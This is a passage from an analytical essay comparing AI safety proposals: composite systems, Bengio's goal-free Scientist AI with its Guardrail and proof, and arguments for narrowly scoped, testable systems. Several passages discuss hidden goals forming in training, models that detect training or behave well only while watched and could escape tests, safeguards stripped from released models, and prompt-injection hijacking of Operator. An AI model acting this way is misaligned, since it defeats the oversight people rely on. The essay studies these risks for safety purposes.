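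Some work seems to need a system that is both general and expert. Aguirre proposes to do this work with composite systems, in which several AI models and pieces of ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor. Some parts may be black boxes, whose inner workings nobody understands, but none comes close to AGI, and only the whole system is both highly general and highly capable.

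In Aguirre's description, a single AGI at a research hospital could analyse all the patient data, keep up with every new medical paper, suggest diagnoses, design treatments, manage clinical trials and schedule the staff. A composite system might give each job to a separate program. One model would flag a shadow on a scan, another would find the relevant trials, and ordinary software would check the proposed dose against the patient's weight. A doctor would read each result and decide what to do next. If a treatment went wrong, the hospital would have a good chance of finding the step that failed. The models might work more efficiently if they communicated in a form that people cannot read, but Aguirre would put human understanding ahead of efficiency.

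He credits the idea to several researchers, including Eric Drexler, whose dissenting view was on Gwern's reading list. Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", from 2019, starts from the fact that engineers build many AI systems, each of which delivers a particular kind of result with limited time and resources. Drexler calls these systems services. One might translate books, while another designs circuits. The services are comprehensive because they include the service of developing new ones, which produces a system for each unfamiliar task. The development process can therefore learn any task, so no single product needs that ability.

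Drexler also separated what a system knows from what it is for. Translating a novel requires broad knowledge of the world, but it is still a bounded task. He thought AI services could even speed up AI research by finding better algorithms while people choose what to develop. Once services could do superhuman work in every field, there would be little reason to build a general agent that modifies itself.

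Commercial development has only partly followed this path. The largest AI companies have mostly trained general models and sold the same model for many uses, although programmers often combine these models with ordinary software. Aguirre concedes that a composite system might take more engineering than one enormous network, but he hopes limits on computing power would make the composite system more practical.

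This is the safety design closest to the well-scoped systems that Gebru and Torres recommend, because each part has a task that engineers can test it against, although the system as a whole does not. Something has to divide an unfamiliar request among the parts, and a general language model is the obvious candidate. Aguirre considers current models reasonably capable of "running the show", in the sense of understanding a request and what it would take to meet it. A language model in this role would be about as hard to test as any other chatbot.

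Combining controllable programs can also produce an uncontrollable system. If the hospital removed the doctor and let each program act on the previous program's result, the system would become autonomous as well as general and expert. Aguirre's limits on computing power apply to all the computation that contributes to an output, so a company could not avoid them by dividing a large model into pieces. A system below those limits would be safe only as long as the hospital kept the doctor.

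### Dangerous tools and unstable categories

A model with expert knowledge of viruses is an awkward case for a scheme that counts properties. If it only answers questions about virology, it is strong in intelligence alone, which puts it in the same row as AlphaFold. Aguirre writes in a footnote that such a model should probably go in a stricter tier even if it is narrow and passive. A US executive order, since rescinded, had a somewhat similar provision for biological capabilities.

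The three properties mainly indicate how likely people are to lose control of a system. But a perfectly obedient virology model could still help its user start an epidemic, much as Karnofsky's tool would help its user get whatever the user wanted. Aguirre does not list the other subjects that deserve an exception. His liability exemptions contain no exception for dangerous subjects, so the virology model's developer could apparently still claim an exemption because the model was narrow.

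Aguirre also expects tools to cause other kinds of harm. People could use them to impersonate others and commit fraud, and employers could use them to replace many workers. Companies already use AI for the fairly narrow task of choosing addictive content for social media feeds. He would address these harms with separate measures, such as laws on impersonation and privacy, and some form of basic income. His answer to whether society can manage powerful tools is "a clear…maybe", and his cautious optimism applies to tools about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025.

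Aguirre's more serious concession is that a large increase in any one of the grid's properties tends to raise the others. A model that has learned to plan a long mathematical proof may be able to use the same skill to plan a long series of actions. In the essay, he estimated how AI would reach human level in abilities that mid-2024 models lacked. He put a 90% probability on AI getting there by combining existing models with known techniques for acting in pursuit of goals, and 85% for planning. The agents that companies released over the following year are consistent with these estimates, but they do not show that AI has reached human level in either ability.

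The expert oracle is the least stable of the permitted systems. It counts as passive only if turning it into an agent would be difficult, and Aguirre admits that this may be hard to achieve in a very capable general system. He suggests training "myopic" models that are deliberately bad at planning, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either change would make the oracle less useful, because people often ask questions to decide how to act. A doctor, for example, might learn about an infection from such an oracle but not how to treat it. If the oracle avoided these questions only because it was trained to, anyone with a copy of the model might be able to train that behavior away. Aguirre tells regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model. Under that rule, an oracle whose passivity could be trained away would count as autonomous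 once its developer released it for anyone to modify.

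## The Scientist AI design: general prediction without goals

If developers make an oracle passive only at the end of its training, others may be able to undo that change. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, wants to leave goals out from the start. In February 2025 he and twelve co-authors published their plan for Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely a statement on any subject is to be true.

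### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances because they cannot move. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when nothing else differs, as when a chess program prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

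Aguirre's three properties distinguish intelligence from generality, which Bengio and colleagues combine in one pillar. His third property, autonomy, covers much of what they split into actions and goals. Separating actions from goals makes it easier to describe a machine that can only answer questions but still has a goal, such as the oracles that Karnofsky contrasted with tool AI. Limiting that machine's actions would not make it safe, because its answers influence the people who read them.

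Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars (intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to act) to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one should prevent most of the danger. Training a self-driving car only to drive limits the car's intelligence. Scientist AI would keep its general intelligence but have no goals, and the only action it could take would be to report a probability. By their argument, either of these measures should be enough, but they want both in case one partly fails.

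A system can acquire a preference that nobody meant to give it. A program that learns to label photographs by estimating the probability of each label has no preference among labels, but it acquires one if its developers give one label double weight. A language model that has only learned to continue text also has no goals in this sense. It usually acquires them when developers tune it on people's ratings. If a user describes a character with a goal, even a model without that tuning will write what such a character would probably do. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a system that predicts the world itself instead of what people would write about it.

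### Averaging over theories

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, each a set of claims about what causes what. An inference machine answers questions using all the plausible theories, giving more weight to those with better support.

A theory gains weight if it makes the observed data probable and if it is short. If two theories fit the data equally well, each extra bit (a 0 or 1) in a theory's description halves its weight, so a theory that is ten bits longer counts for 1,024 times less. Bengio and colleagues describe the averaging in words, but it has a standard formula in Bayesian statistics, where the vertical bar means "given":

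```
P(answer | question, data) =
    sum over theories of
        P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)
```

Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient will tolerate a new drug. One theory, with a weight of 0.7, is that the body clears the drug quickly, in which case the patient will tolerate it with probability 0.9. A rival theory, with a weight of 0.3, is that the drug builds up in the liver, in which case the probability is 0.2. Weighting the two predictions gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A system that adopted only the first theory would answer 0.9, putting the risk of a bad reaction at 10% instead of 31%. Ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence, because a network that settles on one of several equally good explanations scores as well as one that takes account of them all.

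New evidence changes the weights. A bad reaction had a probability of 0.1 under the first theory and 0.8 under its rival. If the patient reacts badly, multiplying each probability by that theory's old weight gives 0.07 and 0.24, which rescale to new weights of about 0.23 and 0.77. The probability that the next patient will tolerate the drug then drops to 0.36.

The theories also show what to test next. A blood test for drug buildup would distinguish these two theories much faster than treating more patients. Bengio and colleagues propose a component that suggests the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty the most, and people would then carry them out. This is their main reason for thinking AI can speed up science without acting as an agent.

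For real questions, no computer can work out the sum exactly. Even the probability that it has rained, given that the grass is wet, depends on snow, sprinklers and everything else that wets grass. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a neural network, the inference machine, to approximate the sum. They compare this with Go, whose rules fit on one page of code but which takes a large network to play well. The inference machine would train largely on imaginary cases generated from the world model's theories, as AlphaGo trained on games generated from the rules.

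Since the world model can generate as many cases as the computers can handle, Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network steadily closer to the correct probability. But that probability is correct only given the data and the theories the world model has found. They compare the search for theories to a nearly blind person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, who can never be sure of having found every one. If the drug harms patients in a way that neither theory covers, 0.69 may be badly wrong. As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest including every theory that human scientists have already proposed.

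### Predictor, Scaffold and System

The 2025 plan contained no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds definitions and a proof. The part of the design that is supposed to have no goals is the Predictor, a trained network that receives a statement and some context, returns a probability, and keeps no memory between questions. The Scaffold is software that calls the Predictor, and perhaps other tools, and controls what is released. The Predictor and the Scaffold together make up the System.

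The Predictor can also serve as a Guardrail. Before the Scaffold releases an answer, the Guardrail estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The Scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk too much. Bengio and colleagues measure the rise in risk as a change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to increases in small risks. A rise from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70, whereas a rise from 50% to 51% counts as 0.04.

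A Scaffold may call an ordinary AI agent and use the Guardrail to veto its actions. The System would then be an agent, although the Predictor inside it would not. Bengio and colleagues accept this because they want any agency to be in code that people can read and audit. That reason does not cover the ordinary agent, whose goals would still be hard to inspect, so safety would depend heavily on the Guardrail's estimates.

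The System may search databases or run programs only if each use of a tool improves the answer to the current question and the result enters the Predictor only as information. Developers must not train the Predictor to influence the world through its tools. If a learned component chooses which tool to use, developers may reward it only for making the predictions more accurate.

Any document that the System retrieves must also go through contextualization, as must all the training data. This step separates what people have said from what is true. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data will record that the society made this claim in 2025, and the Predictor should give the claim itself a very low probability. Similarly, a threat in the data is recorded as something a person said, and the Predictor has to explain why they said it, whereas a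 language model trained on the same text learns to write threats.

The last requirement is that training ignore the consequences of the Predictor's answers. Developers fix the dataset in advance, and they may not reward or select a version of the Predictor for those consequences. They may not even keep whichever version forecasts best after release. They can add the results of published forecasts to a later Predictor's dataset, as ordinary historical data.

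Bengio and colleagues express this indifference as a symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely given everything known, swapping them should make no difference to the training. In one example, a forecast can nudge a counter left or right along a line. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot pull the counter towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. The symmetry does not rule out all steering, because the Predictor could still pull the counter towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

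### What the proof assumes

The proof concerns the risk that training will accidentally produce a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit that the designers choose. At every step of training,

```
chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R
```

If all the networks that training could start from are sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

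If we assume C exists, the proof takes only a few lines of algebra. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and the authors say neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because nothing in training that ignores consequences should favour the dangerous networks. They expect R to be small because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together.

For example, the Predictor might act as a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of networks made any given one of these errors and the errors were independent, only one network in 10^20,000 would make them all. Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But a network's errors often have a common cause.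 A network that had not learned what slow manipulation looks like could make most of the 10,000 errors for that reason, and R might be far larger than the calculation suggests. Bengio and colleagues have not shown that R is small for any specific kind of harm.

The proof also measures danger by the ideal Predictor's estimates, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. Concluding that the System is safe also requires assuming that even an ideal Predictor's answers, each acceptable alone, would not add up to serious harm. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks in one group, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. The analysis excludes deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions among several Predictors.

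### LawZero's progress

Bengio is developing the design at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. LawZero announced the proof on 2 July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, which calls the new framework "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". That is a large claim for a paper that reports no experiments. The paper lists what contextualization has to achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm, and it leaves testing its main assumptions to future work.

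Some earlier evidence supports the method on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues cite work by Tristan Deleu and others, who trained neural networks to propose cause-and-effect models of a dataset roughly in proportion to how probable each model was. Those models were short, and each covered a single domain. As of 2025, nobody had shown that the method would work at the scale of a leading language model.

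LawZero has since gathered resources for larger tests. In August 2025 it received a Gates Foundation grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025). In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) says will be essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. A study that LawZero lists among its research found that existing language models can detect when researchers randomly switch off parts of their network or add noise to it. Developers switch off parts of networks in this way during training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. This finding supports LawZero's concern about current AI but does not test Scientist AI.

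The 2025 plan's short-term goal is a guardrail made by adapting an existing language model to explain and estimate the risks of a request. This would take much less work than the full design, but it would start from a model that has learned to imitate people. Bengio wants to avoid such imitation in the long run, so the full Predictor would have to learn from scratch.

### Predictions that change events

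A published forecast can change the event it describes. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the system what would happen if its answer were deleted before anyone read it. The system then has no influence on the event it is predicting, but its answer may be a poor guide for customers who do read it.

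The 2026 paper treats publishing a forecast as an action with effects that the Predictor can estimate. The Scaffold looks for a number q that remains correct after its publication:

```
q = P(event | the System publishes q)
```

More than one forecast may be accurate once published. Suppose that publishing a 5% chance that a bank will fail keeps customers calm, so the chance really is 5%, while publishing 90% starts a panic that raises the chance to 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the Predictor has no basis for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold choose by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as publishing the forecast with the lower predicted harm. If no forecast would be exactly right, the Scaffold can publish one that comes close. The Predictor then doesn't make the choice, but whoever writes the rule has some power over whether the bank survives.

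### Goals that arise in training

Some safety researchers suspect that a sufficiently capable predictor could develop goals that nobody gave it, such as making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would bring no benefit in training, because the dataset is fixed and later events cannot improve the predictor's score.

Another worry is that the world model could adopt a theory that explains the data and also contains a hidden plan. Bengio and colleagues argue that the plan would make the theory longer and so greatly reduce its weight. Working out the plan would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. They think this threat needs more research.

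This argument about length applies to the theories and does not directly limit what can develop inside the network that approximates them. To address this, Bengio and colleagues add a component called the Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for an answer. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and those probabilities affect the answer. People can check reasons that are written in words, and reasons that do not support the conclusion should lower the network's score in training.

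The paper concedes that a network might contain information that never appears in its stated reasons. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", and the paper claims only a partial solution. A network with a hidden goal would still have to make many coordinated errors about harm, so the paper's reply again depends on C and R being small.

### Agents built on the Predictor

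Tallinn's master program would also turn Scientist AI into an agent, and Bengio and colleagues describe a similar loop. They propose blocking dangerous questions and answers with a guardrail at least as capable as the system it checks. They add that preventing misuse would require laws and treaties as well as technical measures.

A Guardrail helps only while the operator keeps it running, and anyone with a copy of the Predictor could write a Scaffold that has no Guardrail. The design is meant to stop an AI system from acquiring goals by accident, but a person can still give it goals. In this respect Scientist AI resembles Karnofsky's tool, although the Guardrail gives a responsible operator a protection that his sketch lacked.

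The remaining objection is Gwern's, that agents have a commercial advantage because they can run experiments and look things up for customers. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Scaffold can search and calculate. They also argue that the Predictor need not have less knowledge than a language model, because contextualization adds information to the training text without removing any. In principle, one could recover a language model's next-word predictions from the Predictor's probabilities. They present this as a requirement for a useful version and have not yet shown it in practice.

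The Predictor could probably compete better at some kinds of work than others. It is well suited to forecasting and proposing hypotheses. Competing with AI agents at operating a computer is harder, because they can learn that skill by trying actions and being rewarded for the results. If developers trained the Predictor that way, the safety argument would no longer apply, as its authors acknowledge. Developers could put a separately trained agent in the Scaffold, but would then have to make that agent safe.

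In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues thought only global coordination could end the race to build agents, and did not expect market forces alone to lead developers to the safer design. They hoped countries would find it easier to agree on limits if they could get many of AI's benefits without agents. The design's usefulness therefore matters even if agents remain better at some jobs, but nobody has measured that usefulness yet.

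### Questions on any subject

The Predictor is meant to accept any question that can be expressed as a true-or-false statement. A doctor could ask about a drug, an economist about a bank, and a program about the risks of another program's next action. Bengio and colleagues also mention narrower versions. Most research stays within one field, so developers could use a general Scientist AI to train smaller models that know only the relevant science. But the full design has no single task or particular group of users, and the AI-ethics proposals require both.

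## Well-scoped systems: a defined task that can be tested

Gebru and Torres's case against AGI is about what engineers can test, so it applies equally to systems that act and systems that only advise.

### The argument from testing

In the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, they contrast AGI with systems that have specific applications. Engineers can evaluate those by standard methods, whereas undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Written out in steps, the argument is:

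1. To test whether a system is safe, engineers need to know what it is for and under what conditions people will use it.
2. AGI has no stated task and no stated conditions of use, because its builders want it to do anything for anyone.
3. So engineers cannot properly test whether AGI is safe.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. The first is standard in engineering, where an inspector cannot say whether a bridge is safe without knowing whether it will carry bicycles or lorries. The second depends on what AGI means. It fits the "imagined system" that Gebru and Torres describe, but it fits OpenAI's charter less well, because "most economically valuable work" at least suggests a list of occupations, and someone could in principle write a test for each. Nobody has published such a list with its tests, so in practice the premise still mostly holds.

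Jaiswal quotes a stronger claim from the full paper, that the quest for AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". In safety engineering the developer has the burden of proof, so "unsafe" means that nobody has shown the system to be safe. The claim depends on that meaning, since a chatbot that nobody has properly tested might still turn out to be harmless. As *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) explains, the nuclear, defence and car industries have relied for six decades on safety cases like those in Aguirre's rules, and each case covers a system's use "in a given context". A developer who cannot name the context cannot complete a safety case, and a regulator could refuse approval without showing that anyone had been hurt.

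### Speech recognition and ChatGPT

Gebru offered a more practical version of the argument in February 2026, in an interview published as the AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI*. Speech recognition, Gebru said, has a constrained input and a defined output, and its developers know how the two should be related. ChatGPT can take any kind of input and produce any kind of output, and Gebru said "we have no idea" how they should be related.

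Suppose a doctor says "take two tablets at night" and the program writes "take ten tablets at night". Anyone with the recording can see the mistake. Developers count such mistakes with a standard measure:

```
word error rate =
    (wrong words + missing words + added words)
    / words actually spoken
```

One wrong word out of five gives an error rate of 20%. There is no similar measure for a request such as "help me write to my landlord". Two very different letters could both be good, and a well-written letter could still harm the tenant by getting the law wrong.

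The relationship between input and output is the most important part of Gebru's test. A text chatbot's inputs and outputs are easy to describe because both are text, but nobody can write down which outputs are right for which inputs. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) treats a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which researchers can specify with a description, a set of examples, or both. Speech recognition has both a description and examples. A complete description of a chatbot's task would have to cover good advice on every subject.

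How well a task can be defined and tested is a matter of degree, however. A sentence can be translated correctly in several ways, but bilingual readers can usually agree that a particular translation is wrong. Gebru approves of programs that estimate the likelihood that a medical image shows a tumour, though their developers may have to wait for a biopsy to check an estimate. Summaries of reports are harder to assess than translations or tumour estimates, and answers to questions about tax law may be harder still. Gebru does not say at what point a task becomes too loosely defined.

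### Operating conditions

Gebru also compares AI with vehicles, noting that nobody designs a transport device to carry one person or a hundred, or a load of helicopters, by land and by sea. Heidy Khlaaf develops the same idea in terms of safety engineering in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper written for the security firm Trail of Bits. Khlaaf borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving, where it means a description of the operating conditions in which a system should work properly.

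A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. Once its developer has stated the conditions the car is designed for, testers know which situations to try and drivers know when to take over. The developer can also add software that detects fog and returns control to the driver. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle.

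To apply the idea to AI, Khlaaf proposes describing a system under five headings:

- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, including those about whom the system makes judgements
- the components and interfaces through which harm could arise
- protected characteristics, such as race and disability
- assets that need protection, such as data

Assessors then list the hazards within that description and rate each one by multiplying its probability by its severity. A hospital considering a transcription program might list a wrongly transcribed dose as a hazard. It would estimate how often this would happen and how badly it could hurt a patient, and check whether it happened more often to patients with speech impairments.

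Khlaaf calls the risks of general models "intractable" to evaluate because the models have so many applications. As a rough illustration, her lists of 17 areas of application, 19 protected characteristics and eight main roles for people make 2,584 combinations. To support a failure rate of one in a thousand, the 3/n rule would require about 3,000 trials without a failure in each combination, or roughly 7.8 million in all. Computers could run that many, but someone would have to decide what counted as a failure in each combination, and a heading such as "Law" covers both parking fines and murder trials. Choosing one application divides the number of combinations by 17 and, probably more helpfully, makes it clear what counts as a failure.

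A system can have a defined task but no defined operating conditions. In the transcript of Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru describes students whom teachers falsely accused of cheating because a program had labelled their essays as the work of ChatGPT. OpenAI released a detector of this kind in January 2023 and reported that it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Suppose that 20 of 200 essays come from a chatbot. The detector would flag about five of those 20 and about 16 of the 180 honest essays, so roughly three in four flagged students would be innocent. OpenAI had defined the task and measured the error rates, but whether those rates were tolerable depended on how many students cheated and what teachers did with the result. OpenAI withdrew the detector six months after its release because of its low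 accuracy.

Even with stated conditions, a machine-learning model is harder to test than a mechanical part. Khlaaf explains that hardware components fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, because a design flaw causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. Engineers can analyse ordinary software for such flaws, but the design of a machine-learning model determines only how it learns, not what it will learn, so many of their usual methods do not apply. The first premise of the testing argument gives a necessary condition for a proper test, but a developer who meets it may still have no adequate test.

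*Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*, a later paper by European researchers, uses operating conditions, an idea from automated driving, to assess whether systems comply with the EU's AI Act.

### Can a benchmark measure general ability?

If testers could measure general ability directly, they might not need a list of applications, because a system that really understood language could presumably handle any task involving it. Raji and colleagues examined two benchmarks that researchers had treated as measures of general ability. A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring method that lets researchers compare their systems. ImageNet is an enormous collection of labelled photographs, which one of its creators called an attempt to map the entire world of objects. GLUE is a collection of English-language tests that its creators offered as a general evaluation of language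 understanding.

The title of the paper comes from a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, including one for carrots and one for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that general benchmarks are similarly arbitrary collections presented as complete. Their creators assembled them largely from what was easy to obtain, without a theory of what vision or language consists of. A high score shows that a system does well on those photographs or sentences. Treating it as a measure of general understanding goes beyond what the test was built to show, a fault that researchers call poor construct validity.

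Raji and colleagues still see a use for benchmarks. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA supported shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation. These tests resembled the work people wanted the systems to do, and they let researchers compare systems and see whether they were making progress.

Later evidence counts somewhat against the strongest version of this criticism. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, with a single factor accounting for about 80% of the variation among dozens of public language models. This suggests that the benchmarks measure something general. But a safety test has to find particular failures, and a model with an excellent average score may still fail badly in a particular setting, such as one hospital.

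Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe the same problem from the developer's side and call it "generality debt". The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for the later work that a shortcut creates. Developers take on generality debt when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off a decision. For example, a company might release a chatbot without deciding whether it should give medical advice. Its users then make the decision by asking about their symptoms, and the company has to deal with the results.

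The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a model can do, success on data it did not encounter in training, and the variety of goals. A claim that a model has become more general is hard to refute unless the person making it chooses one of these meanings. The paper's call for specific engineering and social goals is less demanding than Khlaaf's, because a research goal can be specific and still leave the operating conditions open. For instance, a team could aim to predict the shapes of proteins long before it knew which laboratories would use the predictions or for what.

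### Face recognition and acceptable purposes

Face recognition meets the conditions described so far about as well as any AI task. The input is a photograph of a face, the output is an identity or "no match", and anyone who knows the person in the photograph can check the answer. Raji and colleagues note that a US government programme began standardised face recognition tests in 1993. Gebru nevertheless told the AI Now Institute that face recognition was one of the "bad things" in computer vision, her own specialty, along with programs that identify people by their walk. She contrasted these with recognising plants and analysing medical images.

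Gebru's objection is partly about accuracy. *Gender Shades*, her 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini, found racial and gender bias in facial recognition software (Fortune, 2022). They tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs mislabelled up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

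The companies then improved their programs. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on newer versions in *Actionable Auditing*, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17%. This is good evidence that defining the task is valuable. Because everyone agreed on what a correct answer was, outsiders could prove that the programs were less accurate for one group, and the companies could hardly dispute it.

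Greater accuracy would address only part of Gebru's objection. At the Truthdig event she mentioned people falsely accused of crimes after face recognition misidentified them, and the use of AI against refugees at borders. A more accurate program would help the falsely accused, but it could make matters worse for refugees, because border authorities would identify more of the people they wanted to turn away. Gebru's position therefore requires an acceptable purpose as well as a defined task.

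Khlaaf gives an engineering reason for this condition. Safety engineers consider the harm a system does when it works as intended, as well as the harm it does when it fails. Khlaaf uses this point to criticise "alignment", AI-safety researchers' term for making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. She regards alignment as a kind of system requirement, a statement of what somebody wants the system to do. A system can meet that requirement and still harm other people, as a surveillance system that made no mistakes would.

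Testing cannot settle which purposes are acceptable. Trail of Bits wrote in its *NTIA Comments*, submitted to a US government agency, that without legal standards, accountability practices help only in assessing claims already specified. An honest auditor might confirm a company's claim that its program identifies 99% of the people at a demonstration. Gebru told Fortune that anyone building AI should involve communities usually at the margins, which would at least give people other than the developer a say.

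The condition also makes more sense for uses than for techniques. A phone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face and a camera that identifies everyone in a crowd both compare faces, but the phone's owner has chosen to use the feature. Gebru's list does not separate the two. People who agree about the technology may also disagree about a purpose, as they do about scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, so two developers could apply the ethics test honestly and reach different answers.

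### Testing general technologies use by use

Computers are the obvious counterexample to the testing argument, because a computer can run any program and nobody tests one for every possible use before selling it. Raji and colleagues describe how buyers in the 1960s compared computers by their performance on sample tasks. By 1976 the US government was using standard sets of mock programs to test functions such as file management and word processing. When engineers use a computer to control a nuclear reactor, they test the control system for that job. Defenders of general AI models can argue that a hospital using one to summarise notes can likewise test it for that job, because the hospital has defined the task even though the developer did not.

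Khlaaf accepts much of this. When a general model is used in many fields, she wants a risk assessment for each intended use, and she thinks it would be unproductive to assume that assessors must first evaluate the model for every conceivable task. On her account, an application built on a general model may be testable even though the model is not testable when offered to everyone for any purpose. This considerably narrows Gebru and Torres's conclusion, but the conclusion still applies to ChatGPT as OpenAI offers it to the public, because OpenAI does not know what the next user will ask for.

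The comparison with computers has a weakness, though, because a language model has no specification like a processor's. Addition works the same way in a payroll program as in a reactor. When the mathematician Thomas Nicely found in 1994 that Intel's Pentium chip divided certain numbers incorrectly, a single calculation was enough to prove the fault. With a language model, good results in one application are only weak evidence about another. Someone who builds an application on a general model therefore has to test it largely from scratch, and should test it again if the supplier changes the model.

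Testers can also start from a list of hazards instead of a list of uses. OpenAI did this for the risk that hidden instructions in a web page could hijack Operator. According to the product's system card, attacks in 31 test scenarios succeeded 62% of the time without safeguards and 23% of the time against the final model. OpenAI could therefore see that its safeguards helped but had not solved the problem, without knowing what each customer would use Operator for.

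However, a list of hazards contains only those somebody has thought of. Khlaaf adds that general catalogues of harm do not give assessors the likelihood or consequences of each harm in a particular application. The makers of a self-driving car cannot foresee everything either, but they have a much better idea of where to look for hazards. Gebru and Torres go too far if they mean that safety tests of a general model are worthless. Their argument is much stronger as an objection to selling such a model as suitable for any purpose based on tests like these.

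Some safety researchers also believe that certain AI systems are untestable, but for a different reason. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Bengio and Russell, argue in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* that governments should prepare for very capable agents that plan far ahead and that nobody can safely test. Such an agent might behave well only while people were watching, and a test realistic enough to fool it might give it a real chance to escape. Giving the agent one defined task would remove Gebru and Torres's objection but would do little about these problems. The group's argument also does not apply to a chatbot that cannot plan, however many things people use it for.

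### Whisper's invented sentences

If a general model can become a well-scoped system once somebody chooses a use for it, developers do not have to start over. Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI released in September 2022, is an early test of this possibility. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet to transcribe many languages, translate them into English and identify the language being spoken. Gebru calls it "one giant model that does a bunch of different things", but doctors have used products based on it for the job she gives as her example of a well-defined task.

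For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in the spring of 2023. The recordings were of speakers with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 187 recordings, or about 1.4%, Whisper added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. The researchers judged 38% of the additions harmful, for example because they described violence or made false statements about people. In one recording, a speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings to the transcript. Gebru retold this case in 2026 with a necklace in place of the umbrella.

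Whisper invented text more often when a larger share of the recording contained no speech. It produces a transcript by predicting one piece of text after another, much as a language model does, so it can continue with plausible words when there is nothing to transcribe. People with aphasia tend to pause for longer, which probably explains the higher rate of invented text in their transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they tried other companies' speech recognition services on the affected recordings. That supports Gebru's claim that earlier systems made mistakes but did not make up text.

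A standard accuracy test could easily miss invented sentences. If 100 recordings contain 5,000 spoken words and Whisper adds one 15-word sentence, the word error rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points. A hospital would have to check for invented sentences specifically, which is why Khlaaf wants assessors to identify hazards instead of relying on a general measure of performance.

Whisper is a difficult case for the AI-ethics proposals because it had a defined task and still produced bizarre and potentially dangerous errors. But the defined task also let researchers prove the errors by comparing each transcript with what the speaker had said. The Associated Press (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said*, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians had begun using a Whisper-based product from Nabla. Nabla deleted the original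 audio, which it said was for data safety, so a doctor who doubted a transcript could no longer check it against the recording.

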